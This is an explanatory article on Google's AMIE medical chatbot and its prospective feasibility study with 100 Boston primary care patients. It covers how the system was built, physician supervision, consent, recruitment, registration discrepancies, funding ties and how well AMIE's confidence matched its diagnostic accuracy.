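# How Google's AMIE chatbot was tested on real patients before doctor visits: study design and physician oversight

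## What AMIE is and how it came to be tested on patients

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a research chatbot that Google developed for medical conversations. Between April and November 2025, 100 adult patients of Healthcare Associates, a primary care clinic at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, described a new health problem to it in a text chat up to five days before they saw a clinician about it. Physicians from the medical center, an academic hospital, ran the study with Google researchers. A physician watched every chat live, and no chat had to be stopped for the safety reasons the researchers had set in advance. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, present the work as a feasibility study, a small early study that tests whether a procedure can run safely in practice before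 later research tests whether it improves care. Every participant used AMIE, so there was no comparison group.

The appointments were urgent care visits, meaning prompt appointments at a primary care clinic for new complaints that were not emergencies. In the United States, the phrase often refers to trips to a walk-in centre instead. The public trial register entry, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *AMIE's Clinical Conversational Abilities in an Urgent Care Setting*, applies the term to any visit to a patient's primary care provider about a new complaint. The clinic's triage staff had already ruled out a need for emergency care.

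At such a visit a clinician usually works out a differential diagnosis and a management plan. The differential diagnosis is a ranked list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. For a new cough, it might list a viral infection first, then asthma, then pneumonia. The management plan sets out the proposed tests, treatment and follow-up. Plans are harder to grade than diagnoses. Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, point out that two physicians with the same patient and information may choose different plans because their circumstances differ, and that often no single plan is best.

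### How Google built AMIE

AMIE runs on a large language model, a program that learns to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. By 2023 such models could already answer written medical questions well. Taking a patient's history is a different task, because the doctor has to choose each question based on the last answer and notice what is still missing. In January 2024, Karthikesalingam and Natarajan presented the system in *AMIE* as an attempt at that kind of conversation.

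In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) describe building the first version of AMIE by further training an existing Google model on medical exam questions, clinicians' summaries of hospital notes, and about 89,000 transcripts of real clinic visits in the United States. But the transcripts covered too few conditions and were full of slang, interruptions and half-finished references.

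So the team had the model generate practice conversations as well. One copy of the model played a patient with a known condition, a second played the doctor, and a third moderated. A fourth criticised the doctor's performance, and the doctor copy then tried again. The improved conversations went into the next round of training. Each round produced 11,686 dialogues covering 5,230 conditions. Because the team knew each imaginary patient's condition, it could automatically discard conversations in which the doctor copy failed to reach the right diagnosis.

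### Tests with patient actors

For their main test of AMIE, which *Nature* published in April 2025, Tu and colleagues adapted the objective structured clinical examination. Medical schools often use this format to examine students, who interview an actor playing a patient while examiners mark them against a fixed list. The AMIE test used 159 case scenarios from Canada, the United Kingdom and India, and 20 primary care physicians. An actor went through each scenario twice by text chat, once with AMIE and once with a physician, in random order and without knowing which was which. Specialist physicians, who also didn't know which was which, then rated the conversations and the resulting diagnoses and plans.

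AMIE's differential diagnosis contained the correct condition more often than the physicians' did, whether the raters counted only the first entry or as many as ten. The physicians listed about five conditions on average and AMIE ten, which would give AMIE an advantage on the longer counts but not on the first entry. The specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures and the actors on 25 of 26. The two specialist measures that showed no significant difference both concern safety. One was whether the advice to seek more urgent care was appropriate, and the other was whether the conversation was free of invented statements.

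Tu and colleagues also had AMIE draw up diagnoses from transcripts of the physicians' conversations. By an automated score, these lists were about as accurate as the ones AMIE produced from its own conversations, and both were more accurate than the physicians' lists. AMIE's advantage therefore seems to have come from interpreting the answers. It was roughly level with the doctors at getting information from the patient, which was to be its main task in the Boston study.

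The format also put the physicians at a disadvantage. They were used to seeing patients in person or by phone or video, and had only two practice sessions with the chat interface. AMIE's replies were much longer than theirs, and Tu and colleagues concede that this may have made AMIE look more attentive. A fair reading is that AMIE outperformed doctors at medicine by text chat, which is not how most doctors practise.

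The later study by Liévin and colleagues, published in *Nature* in June 2026, compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians on 100 scenarios, each covering three visits. Specialists judged AMIE's management plans to be at least as good as the physicians' overall. After the first visit, they rated 95% of AMIE's plans appropriate, compared with 72% of the physicians' plans.

Google also tested other uses of AMIE in simulation. In one design, which Brodeur and colleagues summarise, AMIE collected the patient's history but gave the patient no medical guidance, and sent its diagnoses and plan only to an overseeing physician. It did better in that role than nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care physicians. In the Boston study, AMIE went further and named possible diagnoses to the patients themselves. More recently, Palepu (2026) announced a version for live video, also tested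 in simulated settings, in *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities*.

The Boston patients used a different version of AMIE from the ones that earned these scores. The version in the 2025 *Nature* paper ran on PaLM 2, and the multi-visit version ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The clinic version ran on the newer Gemini 2.5 models with no extra medical training, and its developers steered it with detailed instructions and a fixed sequence of conversation phases. The change probably helped more than it hurt. In automated simulations, Liévin and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash held better medical conversations than their own specially trained system, and that adding AMIE's framework to the newer model improved its history-taking little or not at all. Still, the clinic study was the first test of this version on people who were actually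 ill.

### What actors cannot reproduce

Liévin and colleagues write that patient actors, though a gold standard for examining trainees, "are not representative of clinical care". Their scenarios had definitive solutions, kept to one main complaint and required little reading of old records, which real care demands. The mix of cases was also artificial. Tu and colleagues designed only ten of the 159 scenarios in their 2025 study around patients with no new worrying diagnosis, whereas much of primary care involves establishing that nothing serious is wrong. A system that performs well when nearly everyone is ill could still raise too many false alarms in an ordinary clinic.

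Brodeur and colleagues write that real patients bring anxiety and other emotions, different ways of communicating, unpredictable symptoms, varying urgency, and a wide range of health literacy and computer skills. Each of these can make a patient's history less reliable. A frightened patient may dwell on one symptom and leave out a more important one. Someone who misunderstands a question may answer a different one, and the chatbot can detect this only from the typed words. There was already some evidence that this could be a problem for AMIE. When Tu and colleagues varied the behaviour of computer-simulated patients, AMIE coped with many personalities but diagnosed less accurately when the patient had poor English literacy.

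Real patients are also more likely than scripted ones to raise a concern other than the one they booked a visit for. Two people in Boston did so during the chat. One concern related to pregnancy and the other to mental health, both of which the study excluded, so neither person counts among the 100.

Real patients, unlike the actors in simulated consultations, can also be harmed by what a chatbot tells them. A patient who receives false reassurance may put off care, and one who receives a frightening list of possibilities has to live with it until the appointment. Brodeur and colleagues cite research in which language models underestimated the urgency of medical problems, and in which patients could not always tell whether advice was adequate. If patients cannot be relied on to catch an error, someone else has to, which is the main reason a physician watched the first test outside simulation.

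Patients rated AMIE's conversations well overall, but somewhat lower than actors had in earlier studies, especially on trust, which suggests that patients and actors do respond differently. Brodeur and colleagues say the gap may reflect basic limits of simulated examinations. The comparison is imperfect because the patients used a newer version of AMIE with a narrower task. Still, actors have no private medical history to protect, so their ratings are a poor guide to whether people will trust a chatbot with their medical history.

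### From the announcement to *The Lancet*

On December 10, 2024, Google announced a partnership with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center for a study in which AMIE would gather information from consenting patients before non-emergency visits (Karthikesalingam and Natarajan, 2024, *Advancing AMIE towards specialist care and real-world validation*). A doctor would supervise throughout and could intervene. Karthikesalingam and Natarajan compared this to the way young clinicians train, by talking to patients while a senior colleague supervises.

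The evidence in the same announcement was still uneven. Specialists preferred AMIE's assessments of written test results from 204 heart patients to those of general cardiologists on five of ten measures, and found the two equivalent on the rest. AMIE did better than trainees but worse than senior oncologists on 50 invented breast cancer cases. The announcement also reported that AMIE outperformed primary care physicians on 52 of 58 measures in the original actor study. The version published in *Nature* four months later reports 55 of 58, and both figures are still cited.

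The *Nature* paper came out on April 9, 2025, the month the Boston study began. The study ran until November, and the team released its results in March 2026 as a preprint, a paper that has not yet been peer reviewed by a journal. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) summarized the work for Google on March 11 in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, calling it their first step beyond synthetic scenarios. They also wrote that, without a controlled comparison, the study could not support numerical claims about how AMIE compares with ordinary care.

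After peer review, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) announced the journal version on October 8, 2026. Its headline goes further than the study design allows. Everyone in the study used AMIE, so the study cannot separate AMIE's effect on the patient-physician relationship from the effect of simply preparing for a visit.

### Who paid, and who the authors work for

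Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the study. The preprint discloses this, and Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) repeated it when covering the *Lancet* version. The trial register names the hospital as lead sponsor, but in clinical research the sponsor is the organisation that takes responsibility for a trial and may not be the one that funds it.

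Of the preprint's 48 authors, 32 list Google Research or Google DeepMind as their only affiliation, and 11 list only Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Two more come from Beth Israel Lahey Health, the medical center's parent network, one from Harvard Medical School, and one from Massachusetts General Hospital. Authors employed by Alphabet may own its stock as part of their pay.

The remaining author, Adam Rodman, is an internist at the hospital and was a visiting researcher at Google for part of the study period. Rodman is listed last on the paper and is one of five authors who share credit for leading the work. Rodman is also an author of the multi-visit study.

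The hospital had substantial control over the parts of the study that involved patients. Its research ethics committee approved the protocol, its physicians supervised the chats, and its staff removed identifying details from the transcripts before Google received them for analysis. The team had also publicly registered the study and its main outcomes in advance, which makes it harder to drop an unwelcome result later.

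The financial interest matters more where the results depended on someone's judgement. Rodman was one of three hospital internists on the panel that determined each patient's diagnosis from the medical records, without seeing AMIE's output. He and another panel member, Jacob Koshy, then scored how closely AMIE's diagnosis lists matched the panel's diagnoses. They scored separately before resolving their differences, which guards against one person's mistake but not against a bias both might share. The published accuracy figures for AMIE's diagnoses are based on those scores.

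## The clinic, the patients and their consent

Healthcare Associates is a teaching practice with about 40,000 patients. Brodeur and colleagues list its staff as 56 attending physicians, 110 residents and 15 nurse practitioners. Attending physicians have finished their training and take final responsibility for patients. Residents have a medical degree but are still training in internal medicine. An attending had to oversee the plan a resident made at each study visit. Nurse practitioners are nurses with advanced training who can diagnose and treat patients, and at this clinic they do so without direct oversight from an attending.

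Every patient in the study had a regular clinician at the practice. If that clinician was unavailable for an urgent care visit, the patient saw anyone with an opening, so some patients were probably meeting their clinician for the first time. A history prepared in advance is likely to be more useful to a clinician who is new to the patient than to one who has known the patient for years. Visits took place in person or by telehealth, and the clinic scheduled 1,452 of them during the study period, roughly eight to ten per working day.

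### Who could take part

To qualify, patients had to be at least 18, already belong to the clinic, and have an urgent care visit booked for a single complaint. They had to be listed in the clinic's electronic records as having English as their primary language. They needed a laptop or desktop computer and an active account on the clinic's patient portal, a secure website for messages and records.

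The study excluded emergencies. A person with a possible stroke needs an ambulance, and a chat before an appointment that might be five days away could only delay care. The exclusion made the study safer, but it also left out the patients for whom a chatbot's mistake would be most dangerous.

The hospital's ethics committee did not allow the study to include patients known to be pregnant. Pregnancy changes the likely causes of many symptoms and which treatments are safe, and US research regulations set extra conditions for studies involving pregnant women. The researchers also excluded mental health complaints, because no earlier simulation had validated AMIE for psychiatric problems.

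Patients needed a computer because the supervising physician followed each chat live through the patient's shared screen, and the setup did not allow for phones. They needed a portal account because the invitations went out through the portal. Brodeur and colleagues give no reason for the remaining rules, but most have an obvious use. If a patient has only one complaint, the physicians who later review the case have one final diagnosis to look for. An established patient is more likely to return to the same clinic, where the reviewers can see what happened next. Live supervision would also have been hard to arrange in several languages, so it helped to require English.

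### Ethics approval and registration

The hospital's Committee on Clinical Investigations approved the study under protocol number 2024P000095. Such committees, which US regulations call institutional review boards, weigh the risks to participants and check how researchers will ask for consent. The team also registered the study on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public register of clinical research, as NCT06911398. The registered plan differs from the published account in several places.

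Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center registered the study as observational, under an official title that begins "A Prospective Cohort Study". In an observational study, researchers follow people without deciding what treatment or service they receive. Brodeur and colleagues call the AMIE study single-arm, meaning that every participant gets an intervention. Single-arm is the more accurate label, because nobody at this clinic would have talked to AMIE as part of ordinary care. The register entry also lists AMIE as the treatment, which is inconsistent with calling the study observational.

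The registered criteria, as reproduced on the website Syfrah, are shorter than the published ones. They cover adults with English as a primary language who are seeking urgent care at the clinic, and exclude follow-up visits and visits to join the practice. They omit the published rules on emergency triage, the single complaint, the portal account and the computer. These extra rules look like practical necessities, and there is no sign that the team added them to improve the results. But they narrow the group considerably, so someone who had read only the register would expect a broader mix of patients.

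The rule on pregnancy also changed. The registered version excludes visits for pregnancy-related reasons, so a pregnant woman with a sprained ankle could have joined. The published version excludes anyone known to be pregnant.

Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center registered a plan for patients to chat with AMIE less than a week before their visit, which is consistent with the published limit of five days. The register also lists industry among the types of funder, consistent with the later disclosure that Alphabet funded the study.

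The entry that Syfrah reproduces describes the participants as a non-probability sample, meaning that the researchers did not draw them at random from everyone eligible. A random draw would have let the researchers use standard statistics to estimate how AMIE would do with the clinic's other eligible patients. Because the participants volunteered, that estimate depends on how much they resemble the people who did not.

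### How patients gave consent

A research coordinator screened patients every day. Those who qualified received an information sheet through the portal. It described the risks of taking part and stated that their decision would not affect their care or their access to it. Patients invited by their own clinic in the week of an appointment may otherwise worry that refusing will count against them.

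A member of the research team then phoned patients, and those who agreed received an online consent form. They signed it electronically, and a research assistant also signed it. The team stored the forms in REDCap, a secure web platform for research data that keeps a log of changes and exports.

Patients also signed an authorization under HIPAA (the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act), the US law that restricts how hospitals and insurers use and share medical information that identifies a person. A hospital can generally use a patient's record to treat that patient without special permission, but research usually requires a signed authorization that states what information the researchers will use and who may receive it. In this study, the diagnosis panel reviewed each patient's record eight weeks after the visit.

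The team offered $25 for the chat and another $25 for an optional interview about the experience. Recruitment was slower than expected, so they raised the payments to $50 about halfway through. Interviewed patients said they had joined mainly because the technology was new to them or to prepare for a short appointment. The higher payment may have attracted people less interested in AI, making the later participants a little more typical of the clinic's patients.

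### How clinicians gave consent

The treating clinicians were also research participants. The researchers surveyed them after the visits and compared their diagnoses and management plans with AMIE's. The researchers recruited them from staff who regularly handled urgent care visits, in person or electronically, and gave them an information sheet covering the study's purpose, safety criteria and compensation.

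Seventy-seven clinicians agreed: 11 attending physicians, 61 residents and 5 nurse practitioners. They made up 43% of the clinic's clinical staff, including more than half of the residents but only a fifth of the attendings.

Of the 100 patients who completed a chat, 62 had appointments with attendings, 26 with residents and 12 with nurse practitioners. The 11 attendings had between five and six patients each on average, while at least 35 of the 61 residents had none. The study's comparison of AMIE with "clinicians" is therefore largely a comparison with a small group of experienced doctors who had agreed to work with it. Colleagues who disliked the idea could decline, so the participating clinicians' opinions of AMIE may be more favourable than those of the clinic as a whole.

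### From 1,452 visits to 98 patients

Brodeur and colleagues report how many patients remained at each stage, from the first agreement by phone to the appointment:

| Stage | Patients | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed by phone | 140 | – |
| Signed the consent form | 120 | 86% |
| Began the session with AMIE | 114 | 95% |
| Completed the chat | 100 | 88% |
| Also attended the visit | 98 | 98% |

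The paper also reports that the study enrolled about 10% of all urgent care visits in the period. That figure fits only the 140 people who agreed by phone, equivalent to 9.6% of the 1,452 visits. Enrolment normally means signing a consent form, and the 120 people who signed one are equivalent to 8.3% of visits. The equivalent figure is 7.9% for patients who began a session and 6.9% for those who completed the chat. All of these percentages compare people with visits, and one person can have several visits in eight months.

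The bigger gap is in the recruitment figures. The paper reports 1,452 visits and 140 agreements, but not how many patients were ineligible, were invited or declined. If 1,000 patients qualified, only 14% agreed and the participants would be an unusual minority, but if 300 qualified, almost half agreed and the participants might be fairly typical.

Of the 140 patients who agreed by phone, 20 never completed the form and another six signed it but did not turn up for the chat, leaving 114. Live Well News, reporting on the *Lancet* version, also says that 114 enrolled and 98 finished both the chat and the visit.

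Fourteen of the 114 patients did not complete the chat, but none of them counts as a safety stop. Seven had technical problems or departed from the study protocol, five dropped out because the system failed, and the other two were the patients who brought up pregnancy and mental health.

Brodeur and colleagues write elsewhere that device problems kept roughly 7% of enrolled patients from finishing. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because seven of 114 is 6% and those seven include the protocol departures. The researchers acknowledge that the share would have been higher if the study had admitted people without a suitable computer.

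Screening by the complaint recorded at booking could not have caught the two excluded patients, because they had booked their visits for something else. They were only two of 114 people, but any clinic that uses this complaint to decide who may talk to a chatbot will face the same problem. Patients may have good reasons for not telling a receptionist about a pregnancy or a mental health problem.

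The researchers had decided in advance to stop at 100 completed chats or 200 consents, whichever came first. They reached 100 chats first, averaging about three a week.

Two of these 100 patients then missed their appointments. One was outside Massachusetts on the day of a telehealth visit, and the clinic had to cancel because of a state law. The other's symptoms had cleared up. Missed visits matter because the chatbot could have falsely reassured patients. The researchers checked the records and found that both patients had later followed up with their primary care clinician and had come to no harm.

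Reports of the study mention both 100 and 98 patients because two patients completed the chat but did not attend their visit. The finding that no chat needed a safety stop covers all 100 completed chats. The results on diagnoses, management plans and conversation quality cover the 98 patients who also attended, because the researchers needed information from the visit to interpret the chat.

### How the patients compared with the rest of the clinic

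Most of the information about the participants comes from a survey that 90 of the 98 filled in before the chat. Brodeur and colleagues calculate percentages out of all 98 and count the other eight as not having answered.

Age was the clearest difference between the study's participants and the clinic's urgent care patients overall. Of the participants, 51% were under 50, 39% were 50 or older, and 10% gave no age. Across all urgent care visits in the period, more than half of the patients were over 60. Even if everyone who gave no age was over 60, fewer than half of the participants would have been 50 or older.

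Participants matched the clinic's urgent care patients much more closely in sex and ethnicity. Women made up 68% of participants and 74% of urgent care patients, and the gap disappears if the eight people who skipped the survey are left out. White patients made up 49% of participants and 52% of urgent care patients. Of the participants, 26% were Black or African American, 8% Hispanic or Latino, and 5% Asian, and 86% spoke English at home.

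Fifty-five percent said they were extremely confident about filling in medical forms on their own, which the researchers took as a sign of high health literacy, and 46% gave themselves the highest possible scores for skill with technology. Thirty-eight percent used a chatbot less than once a month or never, while 37% used one several times a week. About a quarter had already consulted a chatbot about their own health.

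The participants were therefore not all enthusiasts. They were probably more comfortable with technology than the clinic's other patients, because they needed a computer and a portal account to join. Only participants took the survey, however, so there are no answers from other patients to compare with theirs.

The researchers also compared the medical conditions in the study with those in the clinic's urgent care visits, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort the diagnoses into categories. Back and neck pain accounted for 12% of study cases and 5% of clinic visits, and skin problems for 13% and 7%. Metabolic and hormonal conditions made up 6% of clinic visits but did not appear in the study. The category for rare or complex diagnoses covered 8% of study cases and about 20% of clinic visits. Abdominal symptoms and chest pain were about equally common in both groups.

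This suggests that AMIE's patients had a somewhat simpler mix of problems than the clinic's patients overall, as expected from younger patients with a single complaint each. Small differences mean little, however, because the study cases listed by category add up to 89, while the reported total is 98.

The study excluded mental health complaints, but one patient's diagnosis still fell under depression or anxiety. The rule applied to the complaint, not the diagnosis. For example, a patient can book a visit about a racing heart and learn that the cause is anxiety, so a chatbot may still have to interpret cases that involve psychiatric conditions.

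Brodeur and colleagues call their participants "all-comers" and argue that their resemblance to the clinic's wider population suggests the findings apply more generally. That argument is reasonable for sex and, as far as the figures show, for ethnicity, but much less convincing for age. "All-comers" is also an odd description of a group selected by so many rules. The study excluded people whose only device was a phone, people who did not use the portal, people whose primary language was not English, new patients, and people with several problems at once.

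The patients missing from the study may well be the ones who would find AMIE hardest to use. The supervising physicians said that older patients often needed longer chats because they typed slowly and had long medication lists and complicated histories. A clinic that offered AMIE to everyone would have more of these patients than the study did, so it should expect longer chats and more failed ones.

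### How the researchers handled the transcripts

AMIE ran as a separate web application with no connection to the clinic's electronic records. The hospital kept the chat transcripts temporarily in its own secure cloud storage. A hospital team member removed the identifying details by hand.

The team followed the Safe Harbor standard, one of two methods HIPAA allows for making medical data anonymous enough to share. It requires removing 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, record numbers, most address details and all dates more specific than a year. The organisation sharing the data must also have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify someone.

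Identifying details are harder to remove from chat transcripts than from forms, because a patient may mention an employer or a relative's name while answering a question about back pain. Adam Rodman therefore checked every transcript again before it went to Google. This was a sensible precaution, but the check was not independent because of Rodman's link to Google.

These steps protected the saved transcripts, but during the chat AMIE had to process patients' words as typed, including any names or dates. Brodeur and colleagues describe the environment as secure. They also write that AMIE's implementation relies on Google's internal infrastructure, so identifiable text may have passed through Google's systems before the hospital removed identifying details. Patients can agree to this if the consent form explains it.

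Even after signing the consent form, fewer than half of the participants felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential, according to the survey after the chat. Some of those interviewed asked for a clearer explanation of how their data would be used. The paper's data availability statement mentions only public datasets used in developing AMIE and does not offer other researchers access to the transcripts. This limits the risk to patients, but outside researchers cannot read the conversations to judge AMIE's performance.

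## What happened in the chat with AMIE

The patient logged in to a secure web page, shared their screen with the supervising physician and began typing to AMIE about the complaint. The patient saw only a chat window. Between messages, the software updated its notes on the patient, revised a list of possible diagnoses, and determined whether to ask another question or move on.

### The model and its instructions

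Brodeur and colleagues built AMIE on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model that Google also offers to outside developers. They gave the model no extra medical training but turned on its thinking mode, in which it writes out intermediate reasoning before it replies. They adapted it using a set of prompts (written instructions that the software sends to the model along with the conversation) and a program that chose which prompt to send at each point.

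The design came from *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning*, in which Saab, Freyberg and colleagues (2025) described a version of AMIE that let patients send photographs, heart tracings and documents during the chat. They accept that a model given one elaborate prompt might imitate much of a consultation, but they added a separate layer of software to control the order of the conversation and keep a more reliable record of what the system had established. Newer models may need this layer less, judging by simulations by Liévin and colleagues.

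To adapt the design to the clinic, the team revised the prompts and the phases of the conversation after extensive feedback from clinicians. They also ran practice conversations in which another AI system played the patient. Google has not released the final prompts or the code because, according to Brodeur and colleagues, the system depends on Google's internal tools and unmonitored medical use could be unsafe. Outside researchers can therefore copy the general design but cannot test the exact system the patients used.

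Some of AMIE's behaviour is harder to explain without seeing the prompts. Brodeur and colleagues write that AMIE "has been trained" to suggest emergency care when a patient needs it, but they cite studies of earlier versions. In the clinic version, that behaviour had to come from Gemini's general training and the prompts. The model's knowledge stopped in January 2025, at least two months before the first chat. This may explain why AMIE placed a patient's past operation in the future, an error that a supervisor had to correct.

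### The notes AMIE kept

During the conversation, AMIE kept updating a summary of the patient, a differential diagnosis, a list of missing information, and a draft management plan. In the version by Saab and colleagues, the summary covered the main complaint and how it developed, age and sex, symptoms the patient had and did not have, past illnesses, family history, travel, and medications. That version also ranked the missing information by priority and used the ranking to choose the next question.

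In an invented example, a 52-year-old woman has had low back pain for ten days. Early in the chat, the summary might note that she has this pain and lifts boxes at work. The differential might list a strained muscle first and a slipped disc second. The missing information might include whether the pain spreads to a leg, whether she has a fever, and whether she has lost control of her bladder, which can signal an emergency in someone with back pain.

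### The five phases

Saab and colleagues divided the consultation into three phases. The clinic version had five, partly because the team made checking the diagnosis a separate phase. In the original design, the software uses a separate query to the model to check whether the current phase has achieved its purpose, and moves to the next phase if the answer is yes. Brodeur and colleagues describe the clinic version as a refinement of this framework, so it probably used the same rule.

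The first phase was intake. AMIE had no information from the clinic at the start, so it introduced itself and asked for basic details and the reason for the visit. The invented patient would give her age and write that her lower back hurts.

In the history-taking phase, AMIE asked about the patient's symptoms and medical background. It generated each question from the current list of diagnoses and the gaps in the notes, rather than from a fixed questionnaire, then used the answer to update the list and the notes. If the invented patient wrote that the pain ran down her left leg, the slipped disc would move up the list and AMIE might ask about numbness in the foot. Supervisors interviewed after the study said that AMIE asked suitable follow-up questions and could steer a rambling account back to the important details. In the design by Saab and colleagues, this phase ends when the model judges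 it has enough information for a reasonable differential diagnosis.

Diagnostic validation began with that provisional list, and AMIE asked questions to help distinguish between the possible diagnoses. It might ask the invented patient whether coughing makes her leg pain worse, which would fit a slipped disc better than a strained muscle. Before going further, AMIE summarised what it had understood and invited corrections. She might reply that the pain had started the day before she lifted the boxes. This step gave patients a chance to correct wrong facts, but it was less useful for identifying questions that AMIE should have asked and hadn't. The phase ended when AMIE assessed the list as well enough supported to show to the patient.

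AMIE then used the list and the evidence from the chat to give its assessment. After explaining the possible diagnoses, it began the wrap-up, where it checked the patient's understanding and answered further questions. It could still change its assessment at this stage. If the invented patient now mentioned taking steroid tablets for years, AMIE might add a spinal fracture to the list, because long-term steroids weaken bones. The wrap-up lasted until the patient chose to finish.

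After the chat, the software produced a summary for the treating clinician and a management plan that only the researchers saw.

### What AMIE told patients

AMIE gave patients a list of possible diagnoses to discuss with their clinician, along with disclaimers. If a patient asked, it also described next steps the clinician might want to discuss at the visit. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, a news report on the *Lancet* version, likewise reports that every patient received a list and some also received next steps.

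The invented patient might read that her symptoms could come from a slipped disc pressing on a nerve, or possibly from a strained muscle, and that her clinician would need to examine her to find out. If she asked what might happen next, AMIE could suggest discussing an examination of her leg strength and whether a scan would help. According to Brodeur and colleagues, AMIE's instructions explicitly prohibited it from giving a treatment plan and left treatment decisions to the clinician.

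A prompt can easily distinguish a next step from a treatment plan, but the difference may be less obvious to a patient. Brodeur and colleagues themselves describe this phase of the chat as presenting "possible diagnosis and management options to consider". In the survey after the chat, more than 20% of patients said that questions about AMIE's treatment plan did not apply or that they could not rate it. Others rated the plan, so some patients may have taken the next steps as treatment advice.

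Saab and colleagues designed their version of AMIE to list five to ten possible conditions, each with an explanation based on what the patient had reported. In the clinic, AMIE's lists were generally longer than the clinicians', and a longer list is more likely to include a serious illness that the patient does not have.

Showing patients any diagnoses appears to depart from the registered plan. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center stated in the register that AMIE would generate its diagnostic and management plans afterwards for comparison, and that they would not be shared with the patient or physician. In the published study, this was true only of the management plan. The register entry may refer to a separate list made for the researchers, but readers would not expect from it that the chatbot would discuss diagnoses with patients. Discussing diagnoses was also one of the riskier parts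 of the chat, because naming diseases gives a history-taking tool more ways to frighten or falsely reassure people.

### What AMIE could not see or check

AMIE had no access to the patient's medical record, so it could not look up old test results, confirm a medication or check whether the patient had reported the same symptom a year earlier. Patients had to remember these things and type them out. The invented patient's steroid tablets would probably be in her record, where her clinician could find them even if she forgot to mention them.

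AMIE could not physically examine patients. For back pain, a clinician can press on the spine, test reflexes and check the strength of each leg. AMIE could only ask whether a leg felt weak, and a patient may not notice a mild weakness that an examination would reveal.

The chat was also limited to text, even though Saab and colleagues had designed their version of AMIE to request and interpret images. A patient with a rash had to describe it in words, which was a handicap in a study where skin problems were among the most common diagnoses. AMIE could not hear a patient's tone of voice or notice the other signs that a clinician picks up without asking. Palepu and Schaekermann (2026), in *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*, list several of these signs, including the way a patient walks, their breathing and visible discomfort.

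Brodeur and colleagues think the missing context led AMIE to keep more diagnoses open, and that this made its management plans less practical and less cost-effective than the clinicians'. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam add that the clinicians also knew the clinic they worked in. Both explanations are plausible, but the study cannot confirm them because no patient used a version of AMIE with access to records or images. Brodeur and colleagues expect such access to improve the results. It would also require connecting the chatbot to the hospital's record system, which this study avoided.

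### A change of model halfway through

After 50 encounters, AMIE had become slow to reply because the research system did not have enough computing power. The team reduced the delays by replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and faster model from the same family. Brodeur and colleagues write that they expected only a minimal loss of performance, but this was a prediction rather than a measurement from the clinic.

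About half of the patients talked to one model and half to the other, though both models used the same design for prompts and phases. The published results combine the two groups, so the figures for diagnosis, conversation quality and safety are best read as averages over two closely related systems.

Separate figures for each model would have been weak evidence of which performed better. With about 50 patients per model, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 20 percentage points in how often AMIE's first diagnosis was correct. The researchers also raised the payments to patients about halfway through the study, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. A fair comparison would have required assigning patients to the models at random.

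The change also weakens the safety evidence for each model. No chats were stopped for safety reasons, but an event that never occurs in 100 chats could still have a true rate as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For 50 chats, the limit is about 6%. Pooling the two models' chats gives stronger evidence, but assumes that the models are similarly safe.

Google has since developed AMIE beyond the text-only system used in this study. The version that Palepu announced in August 2026 can conduct live video consultations.

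### Whether AMIE's confidence matched its accuracy

The software logged AMIE's written reasoning and its list of diagnoses after each turn of the conversation. AMIE gave each diagnosis a probability, which Brodeur and colleagues treated as its confidence. After the study, they used the logs to examine how AMIE's diagnoses changed as it received more information.

The researchers counted a conversation as successful if the first diagnosis on AMIE's final list was correct or very close. By this standard, 55 of the 98 conversations succeeded. In 33 of the other 43, a correct or very close diagnosis appeared further down the list.

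The researchers measured AMIE's confidence by the probability it assigned to the first diagnosis on its list and by entropy, which measures how widely the probabilities are spread. Entropy is the sum of −*p* log *p* over all the diagnoses on the list. Four diagnoses at 25% each have an entropy of 2 bits. If one diagnosis has 85% and the other three have 5% each, the entropy is about 0.85 bits. Lower entropy means that AMIE has narrowed its list, but not necessarily to the right diagnosis.

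To track accuracy, the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the final diagnosis and had it score AMIE's list at every turn. They measured how often the correct diagnosis was among the first three, and also used the Brier score, which penalises misplaced confidence. The score here is (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the total probability that AMIE gave to correct diagnoses. For example, it is 0.09 if AMIE gave the right answer a probability of 70%, and 0.81 if it gave it only 10%.

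AMIE often had a good list of possible diagnoses very early. In the successful conversations, its accuracy was already much higher at the first turn than in the unsuccessful ones, and it improved as AMIE asked more questions. In the unsuccessful conversations, accuracy was about the same at the end as at the start. Yet AMIE's confidence rose and its entropy, a measure of uncertainty, fell in both groups, and the researchers found no significant difference in uncertainty between them.

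Brodeur and colleagues compare this with research showing that physicians' confidence is also a poor indicator of whether they are right. They suggest that the unsuccessful conversations resemble premature closure, in which a doctor settles on a diagnosis too soon and stops considering others. Another possible explanation is that some cases could not be resolved by text, however many questions AMIE asked, because the diagnosis depended on something like a blood test that had not been done yet.

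The successful conversations had an early advantage also partly because of how the researchers formed the groups. They sorted conversations by the final answer, so easy cases, which AMIE could guess from the first message, were likely to end up in the successful group. The findings also call for caution because the model that scored each turn came from the same family as AMIE, the analysis was exploratory, and a study of 98 cases could miss a weak link between confidence and accuracy.

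Even a weak link would make AMIE's stated probabilities a poor way to choose which chats a physician should review. If a clinic checked only the chats in which AMIE was unsure, it would miss many of the confident mistakes. The finding also raises doubt about the design of the phases, because AMIE itself judges when it has asked enough questions. That judgement differs from the probabilities in the log but may have the same weakness, in which case AMIE could stop asking questions while it was still wrong.

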